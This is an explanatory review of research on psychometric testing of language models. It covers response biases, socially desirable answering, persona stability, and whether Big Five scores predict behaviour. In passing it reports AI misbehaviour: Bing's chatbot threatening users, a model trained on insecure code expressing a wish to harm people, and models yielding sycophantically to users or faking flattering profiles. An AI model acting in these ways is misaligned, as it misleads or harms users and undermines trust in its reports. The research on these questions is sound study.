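Acquiescence, a habit of agreeing with items, cannot explain these profiles. It would raise neuroticism scores too, because all five scales of this questionnaire contain more forward-keyed than reverse-keyed items, but all three models score about a point below people on neuroticism. Extraversion is an exception to the desirable pattern, with GPT-4o and GPT-5 scoring about the same as people.

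### Making good answers compete

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) measured how far nine models from 2025 could distort a profile. They created 50 characters with known Big Five levels and had each model answer as each character twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. For each trait, they divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. All five traits moved in the desirable direction in all nine models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

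Okada and colleagues then tried a different format. Instead of rating each statement separately, the model compared two almost equally desirable statements about different traits and indicated how much more accurate one was than the other. For instance, a character might have to choose between being hard-working and being trusting, and could not claim both equally strongly. Counting the preferred statements for each trait would make everybody's five scores add up to the same total, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate each trait level from the comparisons.

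This greatly reduced the distortion in most models, though some still improved their profiles. The estimates also matched the characters' known levels somewhat less well, although most correlations stayed above .50. The test's length may explain part of that loss, since 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

The experiment measures how well a model can fake its answers when a prompt tells it to, not how much it fakes them by default. If a model's "honest" answers are already flattering, faking can change them less, so the model would seem less biased than it is.

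### Separating a trait from a bias

To compare models with each other, researchers have to separate the differences in their traits from the differences in their habits. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, do this with a simple model of how respondents answer:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε.

Here x is the answer to an item, m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, b is their bias towards one end of the scale, and ε is noise. The value of k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the midpoint is 3. When we average over many items, the noise largely cancels out, leaving

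- average answer to forward-keyed items: F = θ + b
- average answer to reverse-keyed items: R = 6 − θ + b.

A stronger trait raises F and lowers R, while a stronger bias raises both. We can therefore calculate the two separately:

- trait: θ = 3 + (F − R)/2
- bias: b = (F + R)/2 − 3.

Sühr and colleagues' agree bias is twice this b, so their 1.5 for Llama 2 corresponds to a bias of 0.75.

Suppose two respondents take an extraversion test. Respondent A averages 4 on both the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, while respondent B averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 1.8 on the reverse-keyed ones.

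| | F | R | Trait | Bias | Score from forward items alone | Score from reverse items alone, after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | +1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Respondent B | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

B is extraverted. A is average but tends to agree with items. A scale with only forward-keyed items would give them 4.0 and 4.2, so they would look about equally extraverted. If the scale had only reverse-keyed items, A would look like an introvert.

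The same reasoning applies to a whole group of respondents. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F will have a low R, so F and R will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, some will have high averages on both and others low averages on both, and the correlation will be positive. When trait and bias are independent of each other, the covariance of F and R equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, and the correlation is

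ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²).

Rearranging this gives (1 + ρ)/2 as the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias. At a correlation of −1, bias contributes nothing, and at 0, trait and bias contribute equally.

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 post-trained models and compared their answers with existing ones from 20,993 people. Each model counted as one respondent and had no persona. Forty-six had publicly available parameters, and the other ten were commercial models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. Every item appeared in a new conversation. The questionnaire is well suited to telling traits apart from habits of answering because it has roughly equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

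These are the correlations between the average answers to the two kinds of item:

| Trait | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | −.82 |

People who said they worried a lot tended to deny that they kept their cool, but language models that gave higher ratings to items about worrying also gave higher ratings to items about staying calm. For neuroticism, the formula gives a bias share of (1 + .68)/2 = 84% for models and (1 − .82)/2 = 9% for people. Across the five traits, bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of those between people.

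Five of the models gave the same number for every item. Excluding them lowers the correlations slightly, to between +.55 and +.74. Language models sometimes have trouble with negation, which is common in reverse-keyed items, but leaving out the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation hardly changed the correlations either.

The 81–90% is a share of the differences *between* models, so it does not mean that bias determines most of each answer. The share can be high because biases vary widely, because trait levels vary little, or both. If all 56 models were equally extraverted, bias would account for 100% of the differences, however small the bias was. Meyer and colleagues' estimates suggest both causes, since the models cluster near the middle of each trait but vary widely in bias.

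We therefore cannot use such a questionnaire to say that one model is more extraverted than another without checking both models for biases in how they answer. The result does not show whether models have traits that a better test could detect.

### Why the scales looked reliable

Earlier studies took high internal consistency as a sign that a questionnaire works for language models. Meyer and colleagues show that response bias can also produce high internal consistency. They use the term response orthogonality for the proportion of items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions. On an ordinary rating scale, these are the reverse-keyed items.

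Suppose models differ only in bias on a ten-item scale, and every item correlates with every other at .60. If all ten items are forward-keyed, alpha is .94. If five are reverse-keyed and the scorer flips them, the models still answer the same way, but the 25 pairs of items with opposite keying now correlate at −.60, while the 20 pairs with the same keying remain at +.60. The average correlation falls to −.07 and alpha to about −1.7.

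This is close to what happened on the five Big Five scales and 24 tests of risk-taking. On tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas reached .85 to .96. On balanced tests, the average correlation between items dropped to around zero and some alphas became negative. Across all 29 tests, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between items. In people, that correlation was −.41, and their answers to balanced scales were still consistent with one another.

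The 24 risk tests included tasks in which the respondent chooses between gambles instead of describing itself. These tasks have the same problem as self-descriptions. If the riskier gamble is always option B, a model that prefers the letter B will appear to seek risk. When A was the risky option half the time, the models' apparent consistency disappeared here too. The models' average bias was larger on risk tests than on personality tests.

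Meyer and colleagues also varied how they asked the questions, for example by keeping earlier items in the prompt or reversing the answer scale for the whole test. The correlation with the share of reverse-keyed items stayed between −.83 and −.95 in all ten conditions. Meyer and colleagues suggest that reversing the answer scale on only half the items might separate trait from bias with less effort than writing new reverse-keyed items, but they have not tested this.

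Serapio-García and colleagues used the same balanced 300 items, so the high alphas they reported need a different explanation. Their prompts varied the characters' personalities, which gave the items large differences in content to measure. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) likewise reports average alphas of .79 to .86 when models answer in assigned personas.

### How much do models differ at all?

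Zierahn and colleagues gave 244 models from 49 families a Big Five questionnaire that they had selected for its content validity. Unsuitable items are therefore a less likely explanation for their results than for those of other studies. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores, so knowing which model produced a score would tell you very little about the score.

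The five dimensions did not appear either, because four of them collapsed into one, with correlations of at least .92. Two scales correlated at .92 share about 85% of their variance, so they measure almost the same thing. A person can easily be open to new ideas but disorganised, and the Big Five would be of little use if such combinations were rare.

Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training moved scores towards socially desirable traits. This could explain the collapse. If post-training raises several desirable scores, and by more in some models than in others, those scores will be correlated across models.

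Models can still differ in ways that a personality questionnaire misses. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as pleasantness, concreteness and association with a gender. They divided each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise.

The "word" part of the variance reflects differences between words that are shared across the models' ratings, and the "model" part reflects a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. The "model × word" part reflects how a model rates particular words after allowing for the other two. It accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for gender association.

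A model's unusual ratings on one quality were also easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other 13 than from those of other models. This is good evidence that models differ in stable, content-related ways. But rating words is very different from having a personality, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences predict anything about behaviour.

### Two habits with different patterns

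Directional bias and desirable responding both distort scores, but they leave different traces. This table shows invented average answers on balanced scales for agreeableness and neuroticism:

| Respondent | Agreeableness, forward / reverse | Neuroticism, forward / reverse | Estimated agreeableness | Estimated neuroticism | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tends to agree | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 3 | 3 | +1 |
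| Tends to disagree | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Wants to look good | 4.5 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Is kind and calm | 4.5 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Reverse-keyed items expose respondents who tend to agree or disagree regardless of what an item says. They don't distinguish a respondent who wants to look good from one who really is kind and calm, because both answer according to the item's content. For the same reason, Meyer and colleagues' method counts answering to look good as part of the trait. The 10–19% of differences between models that the method attributes to traits could therefore include differences in how flatteringly the models describe themselves.

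This also explains why the two lines of research can both be right. Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers leaned strongly toward socially desirable ones when it was given many items together, but that its neuroticism score was unremarkable when it was given one item at a time. Meyer and colleagues presented items one at a time.

The causes probably differ as well. Sühr and colleagues suspected that models agree too much because the people who rate their replies during post-training prefer agreement. Meyer and colleagues object that a general eagerness to please should push all models towards agreement, yet some lean towards low ratings. Their evidence rules out a single push shared by all models, but differences in training could still have pushed models in opposite directions. They offer no explanation of their own for the bias. Post-training is a more convincing explanation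 for the tilt towards desirable answers, given Zierahn and colleagues' comparison of models before and after it.

It is less clear whether that tilt is an error. Post-training does make assistants polite and careful, so a model's description of itself in those terms may be accurate. The change in GPT-4's neuroticism score from 2.87 to 2.02 is a problem because the model was the same both times. We would have to look at what the model does outside the questionnaire to find out which score, if either, is closer to the truth.

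### What improves with more capable models

More capable models have less directional bias. The base models that Song and colleagues tested often picked one option almost regardless of the question, while GPT-4's answers clearly depended on the content. In Meyer and colleagues' study, the ten commercial models were less biased than the open ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. The commercial models' bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as large on openness and extraversion.

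Meyer and colleagues add that even these models are more biased than the average human respondent. This comparison is too harsh because they calculate human bias from everyone's averaged answers. People who tend to agree cancel out those who tend to disagree, so the result is smaller than most individuals' bias. Comparing the models with the median person is fairer, and by that standard the best models are already close to the human range on some traits.

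Among the open models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, bias declined only slightly as size increased, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. Something other than size, perhaps post-training, may account for much of the difference between the commercial and open models. But it is hard to say what, because only ten commercial models were tested, all in April and May 2026.

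The tendency to give socially desirable answers shows no such improvement. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models gave more desirable answers than smaller ones when prompted to act as an assistant. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites earlier research in which the bias was stronger in more recent models. Okada and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's capability and how much it distorted its answers when told to make a good impression.

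The larger models in Tosato and colleagues' study varied less in their answers. We would want that consistency from a stable trait, but it makes correlations harder to measure because they depend on variation. When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the BFI-2 without personas, most items got the same answer every time, even at higher temperatures, so there was almost no variation to analyze.

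## Does the personality belong to the model or to the character it plays?

The studies described so far differ in what they count as one respondent. Serapio-García and colleagues counted each of 1,250 prompts, Peereboom and colleagues counted each of about 400 runs of the same model, and Meyer and colleagues counted each model once. In studies of people, each person is one respondent, but a language model has no such obvious unit, and whether its traits are stable depends on which unit we choose.

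### Four possible bearers

| Candidate | What it is | What a stable trait would look like | Whom to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained network | the fixed parameters, which can continue any text | similar scores under every prompt and in every role | other networks |
| The default assistant | the character that answers when nobody has assigned a role | similar scores in every new conversation, however the tester words the items | other companies' assistants |
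| A persona set by instruction | for example, the shy librarian | similar scores each time someone uses the instruction | other personas |
| A single conversation | whatever has taken shape in one exchange with one user | similar scores at the start and the end | other conversations |

Philosophers also debate which of these, if any, could have a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the options. The hardware is a poor candidate because a provider may send successive messages in one conversation to servers in different cities, while a single chip handles many conversations at once. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the network partly because its behavior varies so much between contexts. This variation is also the main reason to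 doubt that a network has a personality.

Jonathan Birch argues that a lasting conversation partner is an illusion, even within one conversation, because little more than the transcript connects one step of the calculation to the next. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the opposite view, that a character exists within the conversation and can persist even if several models take turns producing it.

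Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch that a network also stores intermediate results for every token and uses them later. In a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, the prediction at the 101st token uses 64,000 such links to earlier text. A server could delete the stored results and recalculate them from the transcript and the parameters, which makes the number less significant than it seems. But a different network would calculate different results, so a conversation that moves to another model keeps its text but loses the first model's intermediate results.

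Most users know nothing about how these systems work. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out that someone who says a reply "sounds like Claude" has recognised a manner rather than identified a network, a server or a conversation. That manner fits the default assistant best.

We can use a personality test without settling who has a mind, as long as the unit we test has scores that hold steady and differ from those of other units.

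### The role-play account

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a part. In the simplest case, a developer puts a short description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue before the user's first message. The network then continues the text as such a character plausibly would. The growing conversation adds to the description or overrides it, so a user can steer the system into a different part without meaning to. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and told others that it loved them. Shanahan and colleagues attribute such episodes to the many rejected lovers and rogue machines in the training text.

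Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than settling on one, and that each new sentence narrows the range. This makes it more like an improvising performer than an actor who has learned a part in advance. They illustrate the idea with the game of 20 questions. A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chatbot just gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, without having an object picked out. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

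If this is right, a model's answers to ten questionnaire items rule out some characters but leave many others open, and its eleventh answer could come from any of those that remain. There would also be no real personality underneath, because the base model, according to Shanahan and colleagues, has no "true authentic voice".

The paper is explicitly about base models, before post-training. It also mentions that a chatbot could overcome the problem with the game by writing the object down in a hidden monologue. Many current models write out hidden reasoning before they reply, so they could commit to an object this way.

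### A character made in post-training

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, start from the same picture, in which a network learns to imitate many characters from its training text and the assistant is one of them. But they think post-training gives this character particular traits, preferences and a sense of humour, which largely determine how the assistant behaves. On this view, it makes sense to ask about Claude's personality, just as it does to ask about Hamlet's. Marks and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes Claude and trains it to have a certain character.

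Marks and colleagues' best evidence comes from training that had unintended effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people. The same training had no such effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues argue that training shifts the network towards whichever kind of character would have written the reply. Someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, but someone who writes bad code on request is only doing what was asked.

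*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a similar effect with fiction. After training on stories about pairs of characters who behaved in opposite ways, the assistant behaved like whichever character more closely resembled an assistant. This happened even in the first reply, though less often than in longer conversations. It also happened with other personas, and with personas in base models, which have had no post-training. So a character can pick up traits from similar characters, whether or not it is the default assistant.

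Developers can also choose the character. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes training 11 personas into each of three small open models. The researchers wrote a set of principles for each persona, trained the model to prefer replies that followed them, and then trained it on text in which it reflected on itself. This training stores the character in the model's parameters, so the prompt doesn't need to describe it, and the first two candidates in the table become harder to separate.

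The dispute is therefore mostly about how firmly post-training fixes the character. The role-play account would gain support if trivial changes to the prompt changed the assistant's profile, or if the assistant were no steadier than any role a user invents. The view of Marks and colleagues would gain support if the same profile appeared in each new conversation, lasted through long ones, and showed in tasks unrelated to questionnaires. To count as a personality in the psychologists' sense, the profile would also have to differ from those of other assistants.

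Some behaviour fits neither account easily. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, replied that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to combine contradictory beliefs about the assistant, as an actor might with inconsistent directions. That is possible, but an explanation that covers both consistent and inconsistent behaviour is hard to test.

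### Shuffled and reworded questions

In the largest study of stability, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI conference, 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than two million answers from 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. The main questionnaires were the Big Five Inventory and a 27-item test of manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. The researchers put the items in 250 random orders and reworded each one 100 times. In most of the experiments, they set the temperature to zero to minimise randomness in the answers.

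Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. For comparison, a model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3, which is noticeable but hardly a change of personality. If the nine items of a scale varied independently by that much, their average would vary by only 0.1. Trait scores can move further when a new order shifts many answers in the same direction, and Tosato and colleagues report large shifts from reordering alone.

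They warn that answers two or three standard deviations from the average could appear as sudden changes in behaviour. But with a standard deviation of 0.3, even three standard deviations is less than one step on the answer scale, and they measured only questionnaire answers. They also give no figure for how much people's answers vary under the same treatment.

Their other comparisons are more informative:

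| Change | Effect on the variability of answers |
|---|---|
| Rewording the items as well as shuffling them | higher in models with at least 50 billion parameters, no clear change in smaller ones |
| Reasoning in writing before answering | generally higher |
| Items rewritten for language models | about the same |
| Playing a Buddhist monk | lower than for the default assistant |
| Playing someone with schizophrenia | higher than for the default assistant |
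| Keeping earlier questions and answers in the prompt | much higher in smaller models, lower in larger ones |

The rewritten items replaced "is depressed, blue" with "focuses on negative aspects", for example. Models' answers to them were no steadier than before, so unsuitable questions cannot be the whole explanation for the inconsistency. Reasoning made models more confident of each answer but less consistent between runs, apparently because they gave a different justification each time.

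A one-off instruction to play a monk produced a steadier character than the default assistant, which is a problem for the idea that post-training makes the default assistant unusually stable. The monk may simply be an easy role, since almost any item about anger or worry has an obvious answer. The schizophrenia persona was less steady, as one might expect, since its description includes disordered thinking.

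The effect of conversation history supports the fourth candidate, at least for large models. A capable model can tell from earlier answers what sort of character has been speaking and continue as that character. Smaller models seem to be misled by their own earlier answers, but only four models in this comparison had at least 50 billion parameters, so the contrast needs more testing. A questionnaire is also much more uniform than an ordinary conversation, where models tend to adapt to the person they are talking to. Zierahn and colleagues count this adaptation as evidence against consistency across situations.

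### The same test five days later

For people, a retest shows whether a trait lasts. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, gave seven models the BFI-2 and several other questionnaires twice, five days apart. This table shows how well the two sets of answers agreed, as weighted kappa:

| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
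|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | .61 | .86 | .73 | .93 | .35 |
| GPT-3.5 | .91 | .79 | .81 | 1.00 | .85 |
| GPT-4 | −.17 | −.20 | −.03 | .49 | −.23 |
| GPT-4o | .86 | .94 | .74 | .93 | .76 |
| Gemini | .35 | .66 | .16 | .76 | .37 |
| Llama 3 | .53 | .97 | .89 | .92 | .85 |
| Mixtral | .72 | .84 | .85 | .92 | .76 |

The models differed widely, and the differences don't follow capability, since GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-3.5. Results also depended on the questionnaire. GPT-4o's openness answers agreed at .86 on the BFI-2 but only .30 on a HEXACO test. All these models are more than two years old.

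Kappa compares individual answers, so it doesn't show whether the scale score changed. GPT-4's conscientiousness answers agreed less than chance would predict, yet its score was 3.67 both times because the changes cancelled out. Gemini's answers on the same scale agreed moderately well, but its score changed by about 0.75 points. We therefore can't judge whether a trait is stable from kappa or the scale score alone.

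It is also unclear whether these results describe the model or a character it plays. Bodroža and colleagues told the models to "pretend you are a human", without saying which human. The role-play account would predict that the results vary, since a model could follow that instruction by playing a shy person on one occasion and a cheerful person on another.

The passage of time also means something different for these models than for people. A person has new experiences over five days, but the developers did not update these models between the tests, so waiting five minutes should have given much the same result. A better parallel to a person's change over the years might be the succession of models sold under one name. The Big Five averages of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 given earlier differ by less than 0.7 of a point on every trait. This similarity could reflect continuity between the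 models, though it may not be specific to OpenAI, since assistants from other companies have a similarly desirable profile.

### Why the five factors come back

When researchers compare models with each other, the human five-factor pattern mostly disappears. When they compare many characters played by one model, much of it returns. A simplified equation shows why:

answer = item average + loading × character's trait level + model's answering habit + noise.

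Suppose one model plays several hundred characters, from very shy to very sociable. Its answering habit is roughly the same for all of them, so the correlations come from differences in the characters' trait levels. If the model has learned that "talkative" has a loading of .80 on extraversion and "quiet" has a loading of −.70, the two will correlate at −.56 across the characters, as they did among the people in the invented example at the start.

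Now suppose several hundred models answer as themselves, and all of them play a similar polite assistant. The trait level barely varies, so the models differ mainly in how they use the scale. "Talkative" and "quiet" then correlate positively, as opposite items did in Meyer and colleagues' study, even though the models' knowledge of people has not changed.

In *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) looked for this knowledge without a questionnaire. They gave open models personal stories and measured the probability the models assigned to each of Goldberg's 100 trait adjectives as a description of the writer. They then used a method closely related to factor analysis to reduce these probabilities to a few dimensions. The largest five accounted for 74.3% of the variance, and Suh and colleagues matched them one to one with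 the Big Five.

The word "rediscovering" is too strong, because researchers had GPT-4 write the stories with a high or low level of each Big Five trait, so the stories already differed in those five ways. The result does show that other models could detect these differences in the stories and describe them with suitable adjectives. For the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, the five dimensions correctly identified whether an author was high or low on a trait 79% of the time on average, compared with 71% for the post-trained version. The base model also did better in two of the other three Llama pairs. This is good evidence that the knowledge comes from ordinary text and doesn't depend on the assistant's character.

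Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, studied models that each answer as a particular real person, based on that person's answers to other surveys. They analysed the twins' Big Five answers as a network, linking items whose answers tended to vary together and looking for clusters. Gemma-4-31B-it produced the expected five clusters in every version of the experiment. Three other models did so in some versions and came close in most of the rest.

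Gemma produced the five clusters even when it was given only each person's demographic details, though its simulated twins' answers then matched the real people's much less closely. The five-cluster structure must therefore have come largely from the model's general associations between traits rather than from information about the individuals.

The twins also differed from people in a way the clusters don't show. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, often stronger ones in the twins, so the answers failed a test of measurement invariance. This suggests that the twins are somewhat stereotyped, with fewer of the odd combinations that real people show. In a second sample, even the people's answers did not form five clean clusters.

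### Giving a model human trait scores

In *Beyond Persona Prompting*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained models to answer like a human population. Their data came from 15,775 people who had filled in a 50-item questionnaire, and they trained on the answers to 30 of the items. As in FATE-5, a small added network feeds the five trait scores into the language model. To create artificial respondents, they drew new sets of trait scores from the human distribution and had the model answer the other 20 items.

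This table gives the average Tucker's congruence between the human factors and those of the artificial respondents, all for the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Respondents | 20 items left out of training | BFI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no trait information | .28 | .23 |
| Model with trait scores written in the prompt | .46 to .50 | .61 to .63 |
| Trained model | .85 | .81 |
| Small network without a language model | .40 | .28 |
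| Two random halves of the human sample | .99 | .98 |

With Llama-3-8B, the trained method reached .87 on the unseen items. Both values count as fair similarity by the usual standard. Neuroticism was the weakest factor in both models, at about .75.

Some of this similarity was built in, because Milano and Marocco took the correlations between traits from the human data and calculated each person's trait scores from all 50 items, including the 20 they later used for testing. But the network in the fourth row received the same trait scores and a numerical summary of each item's meaning, and it still failed on new items. The language model therefore added information about how a person with those scores would respond to an unfamiliar statement, which the scores alone did not provide.

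The weak result for trait scores in the prompt seems to conflict with the findings of Serapio-García and colleagues, who got much of the human structure from prompts alone. The most likely reason is model size, since this model has only 1.5 billion parameters and their best models were far larger.

Milano and Marocco also gave their artificial respondents tests of grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination. The more conscientious respondents reported more grit, as conscientious people do. However, a crude rule that good qualities go together and neuroticism goes with bad ones predicted the published human correlations almost as well as the model did (.82 against .87). Part of what a model has learned about personality may be little more than which traits people admire.

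### Knowing about traits and differing in them

A model can reproduce the correlations among human traits in the characters it plays without differing from other models on those traits. Two models might each portray a hundred convincing people, from timid to domineering, and then give the same courteous answers when given no role. Each model's characters would yield a good extraversion factor, but the two assistants would not differ in extraversion.

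An experiment could measure the influence of both the model and the character by having many models play the same characters, and also answer with no role, on several occasions. Researchers could then calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from the character, the model, the occasion and the wording. Two existing results hint that the character matters more than the model. In *Personality Without Persons?*, the comparison of 244 models discussed earlier, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Zhang and Ma found that the clusters from different models became more alike as the prompts described the person in more detail.

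The opposite combination is possible too. A company could train a small model to be constantly chatty and cheerful, even though it was still very bad at playing other characters. That model would differ from other models in something like extraversion, but a factor analysis of its characters would find no extraversion factor.

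## Do Big Five scores predict what a model does?

A personality score can help a company choose a model only if it has predictive validity, which means that the score predicts behavior such as taking risks or giving in to users. Employers likewise test applicants' conscientiousness to predict how they will work.

Even in people, a Big Five score predicts any one kind of act only weakly, so it would be unfair to expect stronger prediction in models. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, put the usual ceiling at a correlation of about .20, so the trait usually accounts for at most about 4% of the differences between people in that act. Asking people about the act itself works much better. Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner's 2001 meta-analysis found a correlation of about .47 between people's intention to do something specific and whether they did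 it, which accounts for about 22% of the differences.

### Questionnaire scores and tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 post-trained models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In separate conversations, the same models did four tasks adapted from human psychology:

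- **Risk-taking.** The model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earned points, while a bad card cost points and ended the game.
- **Implicit bias.** It sorted words such as "peace" and "violence" between two social groups.
- **Honesty.** It answered factual questions, rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and rated it again after seeing its own answer. This gave two measures, one of overconfidence and one of inconsistency.
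- **Sycophancy.** It judged a moral dilemma, then judged it again after a user had favoured the opposite answer.

Han and colleagues used earlier research on people to predict the direction of each link between a trait and a behavior. For example, they expected extraverts to turn over more cards and agreeable respondents to give in to the user more often. They then counted how often the models' results matched these predictions, which would happen half the time by chance.

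The share of links between trait scores and behavior that went in the predicted direction ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness. The share was 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only the Qwen model was reliably better than chance. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the predicted direction.

If the scores were unrelated to behaviour, we would expect about 5% of the links to be significant, but 24% were. Some of the excess may come from counting repeated runs of a few models as separate observations. Even if the links are real, we could not have predicted their direction from human psychology, and making such predictions is the main reason to use a human trait.

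The count is also a crude measure, because it treats a correlation of .01 like one of .50. When true correlations are weak, some human samples would also show correlations in the wrong direction. Han and colleagues did not give people the same tasks, so we don't know what percentage people would reach.

They also told the models to be agreeable or self-regulated. The agreeable persona sharply raised agreeableness scores but had little or no consistent effect on sycophancy. The self-regulated persona raised scores for self-regulation and conscientiousness but did not reliably change how many cards the models turned over.

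### Asking about the exact act

The same group then tested whether the Big Five was simply the wrong questionnaire. They compared it with one based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. According to this theory, people act on their intentions, which depend on whether they think the act is a good idea, feel that others expect it, and believe they can do it. The questions name the act, its context and the time. For example, a researcher asks whether respondents intend to follow a loss-averse strategy for the next 20 rounds of a particular card game, rather than whether they are cautious.

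Kocielnik and colleagues gave both questionnaires to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The tasks were similar to the earlier ones, with 20 rounds of the card game, 52 dilemmas, 30 factual questions and six kinds of bias. The researchers did not prompt the models to act as they had said they would. Each model ran under 27 settings, which combined three temperatures, three random seeds and three system prompts (one empty and another containing only "You are a helpful assistant"). The researchers correlated scores with behaviour across each model's runs and averaged the results.

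This table gives the correlations for the best scale in each task. A positive number means that the link went in the expected direction.

| Task | Best Big Five trait, same conversation | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations | Specific questions, separate conversations with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | .06 | .22 | .12 | .10 |
| Sycophancy | .06 | .47 | −.07 | .09 |
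| Honesty | .07 | .67 | .53 | .38 |
| Implicit bias | −.03 | −.59 | −.66 | −.63 |

When the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation, the specific questions correlated with behaviour at .40 on average for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, which is close to the human figure. The best Big Five traits correlated at only .06 to .07. Kocielnik and colleagues tested two traits per task in each model, for 88 correlations in all. Only three were significant, when about four would be expected by chance, and two of the three went in the wrong direction.

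The models varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged .75 on the specific questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged −.53, so its behavior tended to be the opposite of what its answers predicted.

Kocielnik and colleagues treat implicit bias separately because people don't fully control it. They compare the negative correlation to what happens when people try hard to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. The scoring offers a simpler explanation. In half the runs, the model was asked about unbiased sorting, and in the other half about fast, intuitive sorting. The behaviour score measured how well it followed the strategy named in that run. The models sorted words in much the same stereotyped way in both. If they endorsed unbiased sorting more strongly, as one would expect after post-training, the unbiased-sorting runs would combine strong intentions with low behaviour scores. That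 would make the correlation negative without any effort to suppress a bias.

### Questions that work like instructions

The .40 is less impressive than it looks, because the questions themselves changed what the models did. As with bias, the models answered questions about one strategy in half the runs of every task and about another strategy in the other half. They gave in to the user 0% of the time after questions about using independent judgement and 43% of the time after questions about deferring when uncertain. In the card game, they turned over 8.1 cards on average after questions about a loss-averse strategy and 18.9 after questions about a gain-seeking one.

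Much of the correlation therefore comes from the difference between two named strategies. Among runs with questions about the same strategy, stronger intentions went with matching behaviour only in the card game.

Giving a model a personality test just before a task can change the behaviour the test is supposed to predict. Even the Big Five questionnaire had this effect, although it mentions neither cards nor dilemmas. The models turned over 8.9 cards with no questionnaire in the conversation and 13.2 after the Big Five items, while the rate at which they gave in fell from 55% to 17%.

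The test with separate conversations matters more, because a model in ordinary use does not have a completed questionnaire in its prompt. In that test, the link between questionnaire scores and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy and weakened for honesty. For sycophancy, the models' questionnaire answers correlated fairly well between the two set-ups (.59), but their behaviour did not (−.02). Across all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clear positive link.

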